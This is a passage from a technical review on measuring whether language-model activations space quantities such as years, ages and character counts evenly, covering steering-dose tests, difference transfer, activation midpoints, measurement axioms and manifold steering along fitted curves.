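Several experiments added the same dose to many items but did not report how the size of the effect depends on the starting value. Heinzerling and Inui scored only the order of the answers, and Zhu and colleagues counted any larger answer as a success. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* applied four doses to 200 prompts that ask which of two quantities is larger, but it recorded the change in the probability of an answer, not a change in either quantity. For birth years and sums, plotting each change in the answer against the unedited answer would use the existing outputs to test whether the same dose has the same effect at different starting values.

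*Pretty Linear Liars*, which also studies Llama-2-7B, comes closest to a completed same-dose test with a much simpler network. This network is a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol, it has to track how probable each state is. The correct prediction is a linear function of these probabilities, so a given change in them should change the output by the same amount from any starting point.

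The researchers used the same edit for a given change in the probabilities, whatever the starting point. They steered from three starting points toward 496 targets and compared the network's output with the correct one. The mean squared error was 0.002 with a regularised probe and 0.21 with an unregularised one. This is good evidence that equal edits have nearly equal effects in this network. However, the researchers edited activations at the final normalisation, with almost no computation left before the output, and chose the regularisation strength that gave the lowest error on this same test.

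A same-dose test scored by the size of the effect remains a proposal for quantities such as birth year in a language model. Modell's experiment with songs, films and books applied the same vector to every title for a given target year, but its goal was for every title to end at that year. In a same-dose test, that result would show that the edit had overwritten the starting value.

Unequal effects can also arise because the model uses different directions in different parts of the range. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an example from MolmoBot, a robot-control model. The researchers fitted one probe to short distances between the robot and its target and another to long ones, and the two probes' weights were nearly orthogonal. When the boundary between short and long was below about 30 cm, the two probes were less similar than two copies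 of one probe fitted to different halves of the data. A dose along the long-distance direction might therefore have little effect at short range, even if the spacing along each direction is even. Fitting the direction separately in each part of the range would reveal such a change in direction.

### Adding a difference to a third value

Difference transfer comes from word analogies, in which researchers add the difference between two word vectors to a third. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) calls an analogy linear if adding the same vector to the first word's vector in every pair gives the second word's vector. It proves that this holds only under specific conditions on how often the words occur together. The test compares word vectors with each other, so it doesn't require a model to answer a question.

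*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) extends the idea to sequences of digits. Suppose a network has a separate vector for each digit in each place and represents a sequence by adding its vectors. Subtracting the representation of 310 from that of 350 and adding the result to that of 217 should then give the representation of 257. The researchers tested such analogies by comparing hidden states rather than the network's outputs.

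This example also shows how a transfer test on numbers can mislead. Going from 217 to 257 changes only the tens digit, so a network that stores digits separately would pass as having a linear code. Starting from 270 separates the two explanations. The same shift should give 310 if the code is linear, but in a digit code it would have to replace a 1 with a 5 in a place that holds a 7, and the result corresponds to no digit. Tests on numbers should therefore include sums that require carrying.

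*Pretty Linear Liars* comes closest to testing difference transfer in a full language model. It replaced one person's position along a birth-year direction with another's, and the output usually moved only part of the way to the second person's decade.

Even a perfect result would not show that the years are equally spaced, because the edit replaces f(a) with f(b), and the model should then report b under any code it reads correctly, linear or not. Testing the spacing requires a third person, born in year c. In a proposed experiment that has not yet been run, the researchers would add f(b) − f(a) to that person's position and check whether the model answers c + b − a.

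Difference transfer can reveal an error that the same-dose test misses. In the invented model from the discussion of steering curves, t = log₁₀ x, s = x and the output is y = s + 450(t − log₁₀ s). Adding a dose α to t raises the output by 450α from every starting value, so the model passes the same-dose test even though t is logarithmic. But the natural distance along t from 10 to 20 is 0.301, and adding that to t when x = 100 gives an output of about 235. A linear code would give 110 and a logarithmic one 200, so the result fits neither.

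Experimenters also have to choose what to transfer. The full difference between two people's activations reflects their professions, nationalities and everything else that distinguishes them. Averaging over many people born in each year removes most of these other differences. Transferring only the part along the birth-year direction removes more of them, but also omits any other features that encode the year.

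A curved layout can make even spacing look uneven. Suppose the activations for 1900, 1950 and 2000 lie on a circle at 0°, 60° and 120°. Adding the difference between 1900 and 1950 to the activation for 1950 gives a point outside the circle, and the nearest point on the circle is at 90°, the position for 1975. If the model treats the edited activation like the nearest natural one, it will answer 1975 instead of 2000. Log distance from 2025 predicts 1980, so the result could be mistaken for log spacing. The midpoint design does better here because the average of the activations for 1900 and 2000 lies directly between the centre of the circle and the point for 1950, which makes 1950 the nearest point on the circle.

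### Averaging two activations

The midpoint design does not require fitting a direction or choosing a dose. On a straight line, the average of two natural positions stays within the natural range. However, the average of two activations may not represent a value between the two values that the activations represent.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) averages probe vectors instead of activations. It combines the vectors for 300 and 400 to estimate the one for 350, using a plain average, an interpolation along a sphere and a method based on the similarities between all the vectors. For two vectors of length 1, the plain average and the spherical midpoint differ only in length. Taking 350 as the target also assumes that it lies halfway, which a midpoint test would have to establish.

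Averaging has produced odd intermediate states for concepts that have no numerical scale. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) interpolated between the input vectors for pairs of words. The models treated a mixture of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, but their answers about whether it meowed depended on the proportions. When asked to repeat a mixture of "apples" and "bananas", a model gave high probability only to tokens related to those two fruits.

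A mixture of the activations for 10 and 1000 might make the model split its probability evenly between those two answers. The expected value would then be 505, as it would be under a linear code, even though the model never outputs a number close to it. An experimenter should look at the whole distribution of answers and accept a midpoint only if it has a single peak between the two ends.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes a different problem with averaging vectors just before the output. Near the midpoint between two contexts' vectors, the most probable tokens are those that fit both contexts, such as "the", while answers specific to one context, such as "Paris", become less likely. This happens because averaging two vectors at this stage averages their log-probabilities, apart from a constant.

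Averaging log-probabilities can also produce a convincing midpoint for reasons unrelated to how the activations encode the quantity. If the unedited answers form bell curves of equal width around 1900 and 2000, averaging their log-probabilities gives a bell curve around 1950. If the curves are instead bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the new peak is at the geometric mean of the two years. In both cases the midpoint reflects the shape of the output distributions, so the test should use an earlier layer.

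Individual neurons can also make an average differ from a natural activation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) shows a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that responds most strongly to numbers near 18, and almost identically to digits and number words. Suppose such a neuron responds weakly to both 10 and 30. Its response would then be weak in the average of the activations for those numbers, but strong in a natural activation for 18.

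The path through the activations can even fold back on itself. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a task in which straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of only 0.06 with distances in behaviour. Two activations could lie close together even though the positions they represented were far apart. The average of two activations on such a path may lie nearest to the activation for a value that isn't between theirs.

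No one has yet used the midpoint design to ask a language model which number or year lies halfway between two others, so it too remains a proposal for the quantities discussed here.

### What comparisons of differences must satisfy

Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave axioms for comparing differences in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). If ab stands for the difference from a to b, the axioms say roughly the following:

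1. Any two differences are comparable, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. If ab is at least as great as cd, then dc is at least as great as ba.
3. If ab is at least as great as a′b′, and bc is at least as great as b′c′, then ac is at least as great as a′c′.
4. For any positive difference smaller than ab, there is a value that marks off that difference from a, and another that marks it off from b.
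5. A finite number of equal steps is enough to cover any difference.

If the comparisons satisfy all five axioms, there is a numerical scale whose differences match them, and it is unique up to an affine map. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, single out the third axiom because it lets adjacent differences be joined. For equal differences, matching parts must add up to matching totals. If the step from 1900 to 1930 matches the step from 1940 to 1970, and the step from 1930 to 1950 matches the step from 1970 to 1990, then the step from 1900 to 1950 must match the step from 1940 to 1990.

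Distances along a line in activation space always satisfy this axiom. If b lies 3 units beyond a, and c lies 4 units beyond b, then c must lie 7 units beyond a. This would hold even if the positions were assigned at random. Differences between output years also satisfy the axiom automatically. Testing it requires measuring some behaviour that could violate it.

*Axiomatization of Utility* illustrates this with household appliances. The experimenter gives someone a toaster and a floor waxer and offers to exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The choice shows which exchange brings the greater gain in utility. A series of such choices can compare every difference with every other, but the choices may not be consistent with one another.

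For a language model, the corresponding measurement is the dose needed to move the output from one value to another. Let D(a, b) be the dose that makes the model output b for an item whose unedited value is a. An experimenter can measure D(1900, 1930) and D(1900, 1950) on people born in 1900, and D(1930, 1950) on people born in 1930. If the output depends only on position along the direction and the unedited answers are correct, D(1900, 1930) and D(1930, 1950) must add up to D(1900, 1950).

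Doses can fail to add up. In another invented model from the discussion of steering curves, two coordinates t and u both equal x, and the output is t²/u. Moving t alone raises the output from 10 to 40 with a dose of 10, and from 40 to 90 with a dose of 20. But raising it directly from 10 to 90 takes a dose of 20, rather than the 30 that the two steps add up to. No spacing of positions along t could account for all three results, so the experimenter would know that the edit had disturbed something else.

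If the doses add up, there is a scale, but it could measure x or some other variable. Under a logarithmic code, for example, D(a, b) is proportional to log b − log a, which also adds up. The sizes of the measured doses show whether the scale is even in x, in log x or in something else. They don't show whether natural activations have the same spacing, because the model with a logarithmic t also passes the same-dose test. To check this, the experimenter also has to compare the doses with natural distances along the direction, or transfer those distances and read the output.

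The comparisons must also cover enough of the range. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies which equalities and inequalities between gaps are enough to determine the spacing of a finite ordered set. For example, the eleven years 1900, 1910, ..., 2000 have ten gaps between neighbours. Fixing the ratios between these gaps takes nine independent equalities, which come from matching each gap with the next.

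Bisymmetry is an axiom about midpoints. Suppose an experimenter has four values and finds the midpoint of the first two, the midpoint of the last two, and then the midpoint of those two results. The final answer must be the same if the first value is paired with the third and the second with the fourth. Averaging vectors twice always satisfies this because of how averages work, so in a proper test the experimenter reads the value the model outputs for each midpoint, gets a natural activation for that value, and uses it in the next average.

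### Bisection and the problem of the response

Psychologists faced the same difficulty when they tried to measure sensation. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner measured the distance between two sensations by counting the just noticeable differences between them. Luce and Suppes object that Fechner treated these as equal steps without proof.

Bisection experiments look for the middle of a range. *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes versions for animals and children. In one, children learned to pick a green cup after 2 drumbeats and a blue cup after 8. The experimenter can then play numbers of beats in between and find the point at which children choose each cup half the time. That point should be 5 if the children compare distances on a linear scale and 4 if they use a logarithmic one.

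The experiment confounds how children represent number with how they choose. A child with a linear scale could choose by comparing ratios instead of differences. That child would pick 4 as the halfway point between 2 and 8, because 4 is twice 2 and 8 is twice 4.

Luce and Suppes describe a theory of magnitude judgments that has the same problem. Its axioms determine the judgments only up to an unknown increasing function. The theory removes this function by assuming, without a strong rationale, that people judge one quantity, such as length, correctly.

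A related experiment tested two predictions about how people adjust loudness. Making a sound twice as loud and then making the result three times as loud should give the same result as doing the steps in the reverse order. It should also give the same result as making the original sound six times as loud in one step. Luce and Suppes report that data from Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) supported the first prediction but clearly contradicted the second. People's adjustments were therefore consistent with a single loudness scale, even though the numbers did not have their ordinary meaning.

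Experimenters can set a neural network's internal position directly, so they don't have to infer it from a stimulus. They can also compare the readout with thousands of answers produced without editing the activations. The confound remains if the model processes an edited activation differently from a natural one, or if the question biases the answer.

The risk of bias is greatest with two-choice questions, such as whether someone was born closer to 1900 or 2000. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, how well someone tells two cases apart, from the criterion, how readily they give one answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this distinction to steering in sixteen language models that have to decide when to act. A dose could move the halfway point in a bisection test just by biasing the model toward one answer. Asking the question with the answers reversed and checking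 unedited examples would help reveal this bias.

### Analysing the results

The analysis should compare codes by how well they predict starting values that the experimenter did not use to fit them. For numbers, a power code predicts

y = (xᵖ + kα)^(1/p)

where k sets the unit of the dose and p is the exponent. A value of 1 for p gives a linear code, and the formula for a logarithmic code is y = x·exp(kα). For years, the exponent is nearly impossible to estimate, so it is better to fit a reference year r, with r − y = (r − x)·exp(−kα). An experimenter might fit each code to people born in the 1900s, 1920s, 1940s and 1960s, then predict the answers for those born in the decades between and after.

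Estimating p or r is more informative than testing only which code fits best. For example, if the exponent is 0.9, the dose that takes 10 to 20 should take 100 to 112, which for many purposes is close enough to the 110 expected under a linear code.

Before seeing the results, researchers must decide how far apart two effects can be and still count as equal. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* offers a precedent, because it registered its hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. Suppose an experimenter applies the dose that moves 1900 to 1950 at both years, then subtracts the average shift at 1900 from the average shift at 1950. A linear code predicts a difference of 0 years, a code in the log of the calendar year predicts 1.3, and a code in log distance from 2025 predicts −20. If the margin is 10 years either way, a result within it would rule out log distance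 from 2025 but not the log of the calendar year.

The usual equivalence test then requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. These results show why an ordinary significance test is not enough:

| Difference in shift, with 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equal within 10 years? |
|---|---|---|
| −8 (−26 to 10) | Not significantly | Not established, and −20 remains possible |
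| −3 (−5 to −1) | Yes | Yes |
| −20 (−26 to −14) | Yes | No |

The first result would be easy to misreport as evidence of equal effects. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 years, testing ten people at each starting value gives an interval of about ±18 years, which is too wide to fit inside the margin. With a hundred people at each value, the interval is about ±6 years.

The sampling unit in these calculations is the person rather than the answer. Heinzerling and Inui tested 80 doses for each of 100 people, which produced 8,000 answers for a single direction, but all the answers for one person depend on the same activation. Braun found that steering can move some items in the wrong direction, so testing more doses on the same few items cannot show how widely an effect holds. One remedy is to estimate uncertainty by resampling people, keeping each person's answers together.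 *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* had a similar problem because it compared 26 numbers in 325 pairs, so its significance test shuffled the numbers instead of treating the pairs as independent.

People born in 1900 and 1950 also differ in how famous they are and what they are famous for. An experimenter could avoid this by using invented people and stating their birth years in the prompt, so that the same name appears with every starting year. Using several neighbouring years for each starting point also helps, because if a model gives certain answers too often, such as 1929 and 1957, its answer may jump 28 years from one start and not change from another.

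The added vector has to be the same at every starting value. If activations for larger values are longer, scaling the vector to the length of each activation would give larger values a larger dose. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* avoids this by scaling its vector to the average length of all the activations. It also limits the doses to a range in which the model's sensitivity stays within 25% of its unsteered value. To check its results, it chooses the dose on one half of the questions and measures the effect on the other. A test of equal differences could adopt all three practices.

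### From results to conclusions

The conclusions below apply to the tested model, layer, prompt and range of values.

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Shifts are equal within the margin, the rival codes' predictions fall outside it, doses add up, and transferred natural differences have the expected effect | The direction has interval structure in x |
| Shifts are equal within the margin, but a rival code's predictions fall inside it too | Effects are nearly equal in x, but the test cannot choose between the codes |
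| Equal doses have equal effects, but transferred natural differences do not | The model responds evenly to edits, but natural values may have uneven spacing |
| Shifts are proportional to the starting value, midpoints are geometric means, doses add up, and transfers agree | The direction has interval structure in log x and only ordinal structure in x |
| Shifts shrink toward a reference year | The code may measure log distance from that year, or the path may be curved |
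| Answers stay in order, but doses do not add up | The output responds in order, but these edits cannot establish the spacing |
| Shifts are equal only within part of the range | Interval structure is possible in that part, and the model may use another direction elsewhere |
| Every starting value leads to nearly the same answer | The edit overwrites the value, so the test says nothing about spacing |
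| The average of two activations gives two peaks, one at each end | The model has not reported a midpoint |
| Shifts do not differ significantly, but the confidence interval extends beyond the margin | No conclusion about equal differences |

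## Taking equal steps along a curved path

When activations lie on a curve, both difference transfer and steering along a straight line can make even spacing look uneven. Suppose the days of the week lie at equal distances around a circle, and an experimenter steers from Monday to Thursday along the straight line between them. The two days are 154° apart, so the middle of the line is close to the centre of the circle, where all seven days are almost equally far away.

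Suppose also that each edited activation affects the model the same way as the nearest point on the circle. A quarter of the way along the line, that point is only 0.23 days past Monday, instead of the 0.75 that even progress would give. Three-quarters of the way along, it is 2.77 days past Monday, which is almost Thursday. Most of the change happens in the middle of the line, where the edited activation is least like a natural one.

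An *activation manifold* is the curve or surface on which a model's natural activations for a quantity lie. An edit that follows the manifold stays close to natural activations. The experimenter then has to decide what counts as an equal step.

### Fitting a curve and measuring along it

A researcher starts with prompts whose correct answers cover the range of values, records an activation for each prompt, and averages the activations for each value. PCA typically reduces the averages to a few dozen dimensions. A cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that meet smoothly, then joins the reduced averages into a curve.

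The spline needs a coordinate u to mark places along the curve. The coordinate works like numbered posts beside a road, which need not stand at equal distances. To measure arc length, the researcher cuts the curve into many short pieces and adds up their lengths:

S = Σ ‖s(uᵢ) − s(uᵢ₋₁)‖

Here s(u) is the point on the curve at coordinate u. To take ten equal steps between two values, the researcher finds the coordinates at which S reaches one tenth, two tenths and so on of the total length between them.

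Noise can make uneven steps look more even. If two neighbouring averages are a distance d apart, and the noise in each has total variance v, the measured squared distance is d² + 2v on average. When v is 1, true steps of 1 and 3 come out at about 1.7 and 3.3, so their ratio falls from 3 to less than 2. *How high is 'high'?* (Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) derives the same kind of constant for distances between noisy high-dimensional data points. One remedy is to estimate each step twice, from separate halves of the prompts, and take the dot product of the two estimates. If the noise in the two halves is independent, this dot product equals d² on average.

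### Steering Llama along fitted curves

The most direct test of curved steering is in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28, by which point the model has computed the answer. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, kept 64 principal components, and fitted a spline that passes through every average.

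They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, plus one entry for all other tokens. They measured the difference between two lists, p and q, by the Hellinger distance, ‖√p − √q‖/√2, which runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no overlap. They then checked whether path lengths along the activation curve match those along the output curve.

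Next, the researchers steered between pairs of values. For each pair, they took 50 points on the activation curve and 50 on the straight line between the two averages. They put each point into the model and averaged the output over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved smoothly through neighbouring answers. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any valid answer. They scored each path by adding up the distances from its 50 outputs to the curve of natural outputs.

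They also ran the test in reverse, picking 20 points along the output curve and searching for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search began on the straight line, but the activations it found bent toward the activation curve. An R² of 1 would mean that these activations lay exactly on the activation curve.

| Measure | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
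| Number of values | 7 | 12 | 24 | 91 |
| Number of prompts | 49 | 84 | 48 | 909 |
| Correlation of output path length with activation path length | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation of output path length with straight activation distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Distance from natural outputs, curved steering | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Distance from natural outputs, straight steering | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
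| Reverse test, R² of the recovered path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Reverse test, R² of the straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The reverse test is good evidence that the curve matters for the model's outputs, because the search was based only on those outputs and did not use the activation curve. The match is weakest for ages, the only one of the four tasks with a numerical scale. The average for each letter uses only two prompts, so noise may affect the letter distances more than the others.

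The researchers found similar correlations for words that the model had learned to place on a grid from the prompt alone. They also tested a video model that predicts the movement of a car in a valley. Activation and output path lengths in the video model correlated at 0.996, but the researchers calculated the "output" from the distances between an activation and the average activations for different car positions. This method guaranteed some agreement between the two geometries.

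### How much of the benefit comes from the curve?

The two kinds of steering also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. The curved edit replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, whereas the straight edit replaced the whole activation. This difference could partly explain the lower scores for straight steering.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran the same four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and limited both edits to 64 components. The curved path's advantage nearly disappeared. On weekdays, the distance from natural outputs was 0.1011 for the curved path and 0.1014 for the straight one. The curved path did slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages.

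This result is inconclusive because neither edit steered the model reliably on two of the tasks. At the end of the path, the target was the most probable answer for only 29% of weekday pairs and 42% of letter pairs. If an edit barely affects the model, its outputs will stay close to its natural ones whichever path the edit follows.

The results for ages are more informative because both edits always ended with the target as the top answer. On the curved path, an average of 95% of the intermediate ages became the top answer at some point, but the outputs were slightly further from natural ones than on the straight path. A test of order or spacing should therefore check the answers themselves as well as how natural the outputs are.

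Other methods curve the path without fitting a curve through known values. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) maps activations into a space built from polynomial combinations of their entries, takes a straight step there, and maps the result back. In two small language models, this steered traits such as power-seeking better than straight steering did. The method measures each step in the polynomial space, so equal steps need not cover equal arc lengths or equal differences in age.

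### Matching path lengths without matching years

The correlation of 0.999 for ages compares activations with outputs and does not involve years. The step from age 10 to 11 could be ten times as long as the step from 90 to 91 on both curves, and their path lengths would still match perfectly.

The length of the output path depends heavily on how uncertain the model is. Suppose the probabilities for each age form a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ years. Moving the curve by one year then adds about 0.35/σ to the length, so doubling the uncertainty halves the length added. Output path length therefore measures years in units of the model's uncertainty, much like Fechner's scale of sensation. If uncertainty grew in proportion to age, as in Weber's law, the length would grow with the logarithm of age.

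If a model were certain of every answer, any two different answers would instead be equally far apart, so the path length would count the answers along the way. This count gives even spacing in years when the list contains every whole year. But if the experimenter left out the ages from 21 to 29, the step from 20 to 30 would be as short as the step from 30 to 31.

Path lengths can also correlate highly when individual steps differ. For example, if all 90 steps between neighbouring ages had length 2 on one curve but alternated between 1 and 3 on the other, the path lengths over all pairs of ages would correlate at 0.9999, because the differences cancel out over longer distances. A steady change in the ratio of output length to activation length lowers the correlation more. A correlation of 0.999 allows this ratio to change by about 22% in total from the youngest age to the oldest, and a doubling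 would lower the correlation to 0.989. The result for ages is therefore good evidence that the two curves have similar large-scale spacing, whether or not that spacing is even.

The steering paths also cannot show that ages are evenly spaced in activation space. The model's orderly answers are evidence only of the ages' order. For ages and letters, the researchers used each value's place in the ordered list as the spline's coordinate and spaced the 50 points evenly in that coordinate. Each step therefore covers the same number of years by construction, about 1.1 on the path from 36 to 91. Since the curve passes through the average activation for every age, a model that decodes those averages correctly will output ages at an even pace, however unevenly the averages are spaced.

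For weekdays and months, the coordinate was the angle around the loop in the first two principal components. This angle comes from the activations, so equal steps in it could have tested spacing. But the researchers scored how natural the outputs were, not how far the answer moved at each step.

### When path lengths recover a feature's own distances

Modell and colleagues compare path length directly with an outside quantity. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the number of years between two dates. They prove that path lengths in activation space recover this distance, up to a choice of unit, under two assumptions:

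- **Continuous correspondence.** After scaling to length 1, each value has exactly one activation vector, and the vector changes continuously with the value.
- **Local similarity.** For nearby values, the cosine similarity of their vectors is g(d²), where g is a smooth function with a negative slope at zero.

The main step of the argument is short. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Identical values have a similarity of 1, so g(0) = 1, and for a small difference d the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d². The distance between the vectors is therefore about

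d√(−2g′(0))

Adding up many small steps shows that the length of a path in activation space equals the feature's own path length times the constant √(−2g′(0)). This holds whichever way the curve bends.

The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption, that g is the same everywhere. This means that a small difference of a given size must have the same length at every point on the scale. The theorem extends this property from small differences to long paths, but it doesn't identify which distance has the property, so researchers have to propose one and test it.

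Modell and colleagues first proposed that distances between years in GPT-2 small match calendar distance. To test this, they linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest routes through the resulting network. The routes between recent years were too long to fit calendar distance, so they switched to a logarithmic formula, log(2019 − year).

The researchers chose the formula after seeing these results, so the choice of 2019 needs testing on other models. They were right to look beyond a single correlation, because path lengths that followed the logarithmic formula exactly would still correlate with calendar distance at about 0.93.

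The same method can also provide evidence of even spacing. In an OpenAI text-embedding model, path lengths between dates of the year correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them around the calendar. This worked only after the researchers reduced the embeddings to their first few principal components. One mistaken link between distant parts of a curve can also shorten many paths, and the researchers warn that such networks often need pruning by hand.

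In a similar comparison from neuroscience, Sansford and colleagues reanalysed recordings of grid cells, neurons that track an animal's location, and found evidence that the geometry of their activity preserves distances in physical space. To support a claim that Llama spaces ages evenly, we would likewise need to match the geometry of its activations to something outside the model.

### Equal steps in arc length

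To test for interval structure on a curve, an experimenter should take equal steps in arc length and score the change in the reported value at each step. The table shows the answers expected along a path from age 20 to age 80 if the model reads every point on the curve correctly.

| Placement of the points | Spacing of ages along the curve | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three-quarters of the way |
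|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps in the age label | Any | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Equal steps in arc length | Even | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Equal steps in arc length | Logarithmic | 28 | 40 | 57 |

The experimenter should compute the spline's coordinate from the activations, for instance from the distances between neighbouring averages, and use the labels only to order the averages. The experimenter should test points between the averages as well as on them, using prompts left out of the fit. As in the midpoint design, an answer should count only if the probabilities have a single peak near it.

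If the model answers correctly at the average activation for each age, the measured arc lengths already predict most of the intervention's results. The intervention tests whether the model's answers match those predictions, including at points on the curve that aren't the average for any age.

*The Shape of Beliefs* describes a setting well suited to this test, in which Llama-3.2-1B read long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so we can calculate the mean of its output. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve.

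The researchers then steered activations from a mean of 300 toward 700. To follow a straight path, they added a multiple of the difference between the average activations for those two means. When the output's mean reached 500, its standard deviation was well above 100. Steering along a spline through the average activations moved the mean while keeping the standard deviation largely unchanged. A third method, which followed the pattern of probe vectors for different means, also preserved the standard deviation, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

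The widening on the straight path is somewhat surprising because the researchers describe this edit for the last layer. There, as with midpoints, averaging the vectors for two bell curves of equal width should give another bell curve of that width. The model's probabilities far from the mean may not follow a bell curve closely enough for this to hold.

A wide output is sometimes natural. When the numbers in the prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's output quickly moved to the new mean but became wider, and it took about 300 tokens to narrow again. An edit can therefore move activations off the curve for one standard deviation and still leave them close to activations the model produces naturally in other circumstances.

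These results concern the width of the output and don't show how the means are spaced. In an equal-step test, each of eight equal arc-length steps should raise the mean by 50 if the spacing is even. If it is logarithmic, the mean at the halfway point should be 458 instead of 500, a difference that is easy to detect. The researchers could not predict activations for new combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the separate effects of each, so the spacing of the means may depend on the width. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test at several standard deviations.

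### How a model counts characters

When an experimenter replaces one natural activation with another, the experimenter takes the step along the path, not the model. Finding an operation inside the model that treats equal differences alike would be stronger evidence of interval structure. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic.

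"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" examines how a language model decides where to break lines in text with a fixed width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance in these averages.

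A curve helps because neighbouring counts must have distinguishable activations. Fitting 150 well-separated positions along one straight direction would require an enormous range of activation lengths. Normalisation makes this worse by squeezing distant positions together. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart while all the activations stay about equally long.

Precision seems to fall as the count rises. Ten features (patterns that a separate tool found in the activations) each respond to a range of counts, and these ranges widen at higher counts. Probes that choose among the 150 possible counts have a typical error of about 5 characters. The widening is consistent with both a curve that gives less length to each character at higher counts and an evenly spaced curve with more noise at the upper end.

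Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by editing the activations of the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers, of a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. They subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, and editing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough. The experiment shows that the model uses the count, but a yes-or-no decision about a line break provides little evidence about spacing along the curve.

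Attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, compare vectors by their dot products. The researchers found heads that compare the current character count with the line width. Their weights rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product is then largest when the line is a certain number of characters short of full. The same weights work for many line widths, so the heads must respond similarly to the same difference between count and width, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide.

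Several such heads have different offsets, and their combined output gives what the researchers call an "evenly spaced representation" of the number of characters remaining. This is the best evidence of interval structure on a curve from the experiments discussed here. However, the researchers summarise each head by its average offset, which could hide a gradual change between short and long lines.

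An experimenter could use this mechanism to test other quantities. If a value x has coordinates cos kx and sin kx, adding 10 to x rotates the activation by the same angle from every starting value. If the coordinates use log x instead, rotating by a fixed angle multiplies x by a fixed factor. To test age, for example, the experimenter would fit one matrix that maps the average activation for each age to the average for an age ten years higher, then apply it to activations for ages left out of the fit. If the model encodes age linearly, its answers should rise by ten years each time. The test needs held-out ages because a large matrix can fit a short list of pairs whatever their spacing.

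### Arc length depends on the inner product

Any invertible change of basis preserves ratios of distances along a straight line, but it can change ratios of arc lengths along a curve. An earlier example placed years on a curve with coordinates x and x², where x is the number of decades since 1900. With ordinary distances, the arc from 1950 to 1970 is 5.2 times as long as the arc from 1900 to 1920. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold reduces the ratio to 1.5. Later weights can compensate exactly for the stretch, so both versions describe the same model. "Equal arc length" therefore has no definite meaning without a choice of inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles.

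Researchers make this choice whenever they use ordinary distances after PCA. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* proposes two alternatives. One lengthens distances where natural activations are rare and shortens them where they are common. If the quantity were age, the spacing would then depend partly on how many prompts the experimenter collected for each age.

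The other alternative takes its distances from the outputs. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that shows how the square roots of the output probabilities respond to small changes in the activation. The length of a small step dh is then ‖J dh‖. If we change the basis by a matrix A, the step becomes A dh and the derivatives become JA⁻¹, so the length stays the same:

JA⁻¹ · A dh = J dh

Oozeer and colleagues argue that activation space has no canonical metric, but that this construction is a principled way to choose one because activations matter only through their effect on outputs. They calculated the metric exactly for weekdays by differentiating through the model's last layers. They also trained a small network to approximate it with much less computation. Paths from the two methods differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints.

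J is insensitive to most directions in activation space, so in practice researchers add a small multiple of ordinary distance. This makes the result depend slightly on the basis again.

An output metric can measure length along a fitted curve, but it is poorly suited to choosing the path. Suppose the output probabilities form bell curves centered on ages 36 and 91, each with a standard deviation of one year. Moving through every age between them covers an output length of about 19. Fading out the first curve while fading in the second covers only about 1.1, so the shortest path skips the ages in between. Oozeer and colleagues saw a similar result when they steered with their learned metric. Their paths reached the target age, but only 14% of the intermediate ages became the top answer at any point, compared with 95% on the spline.

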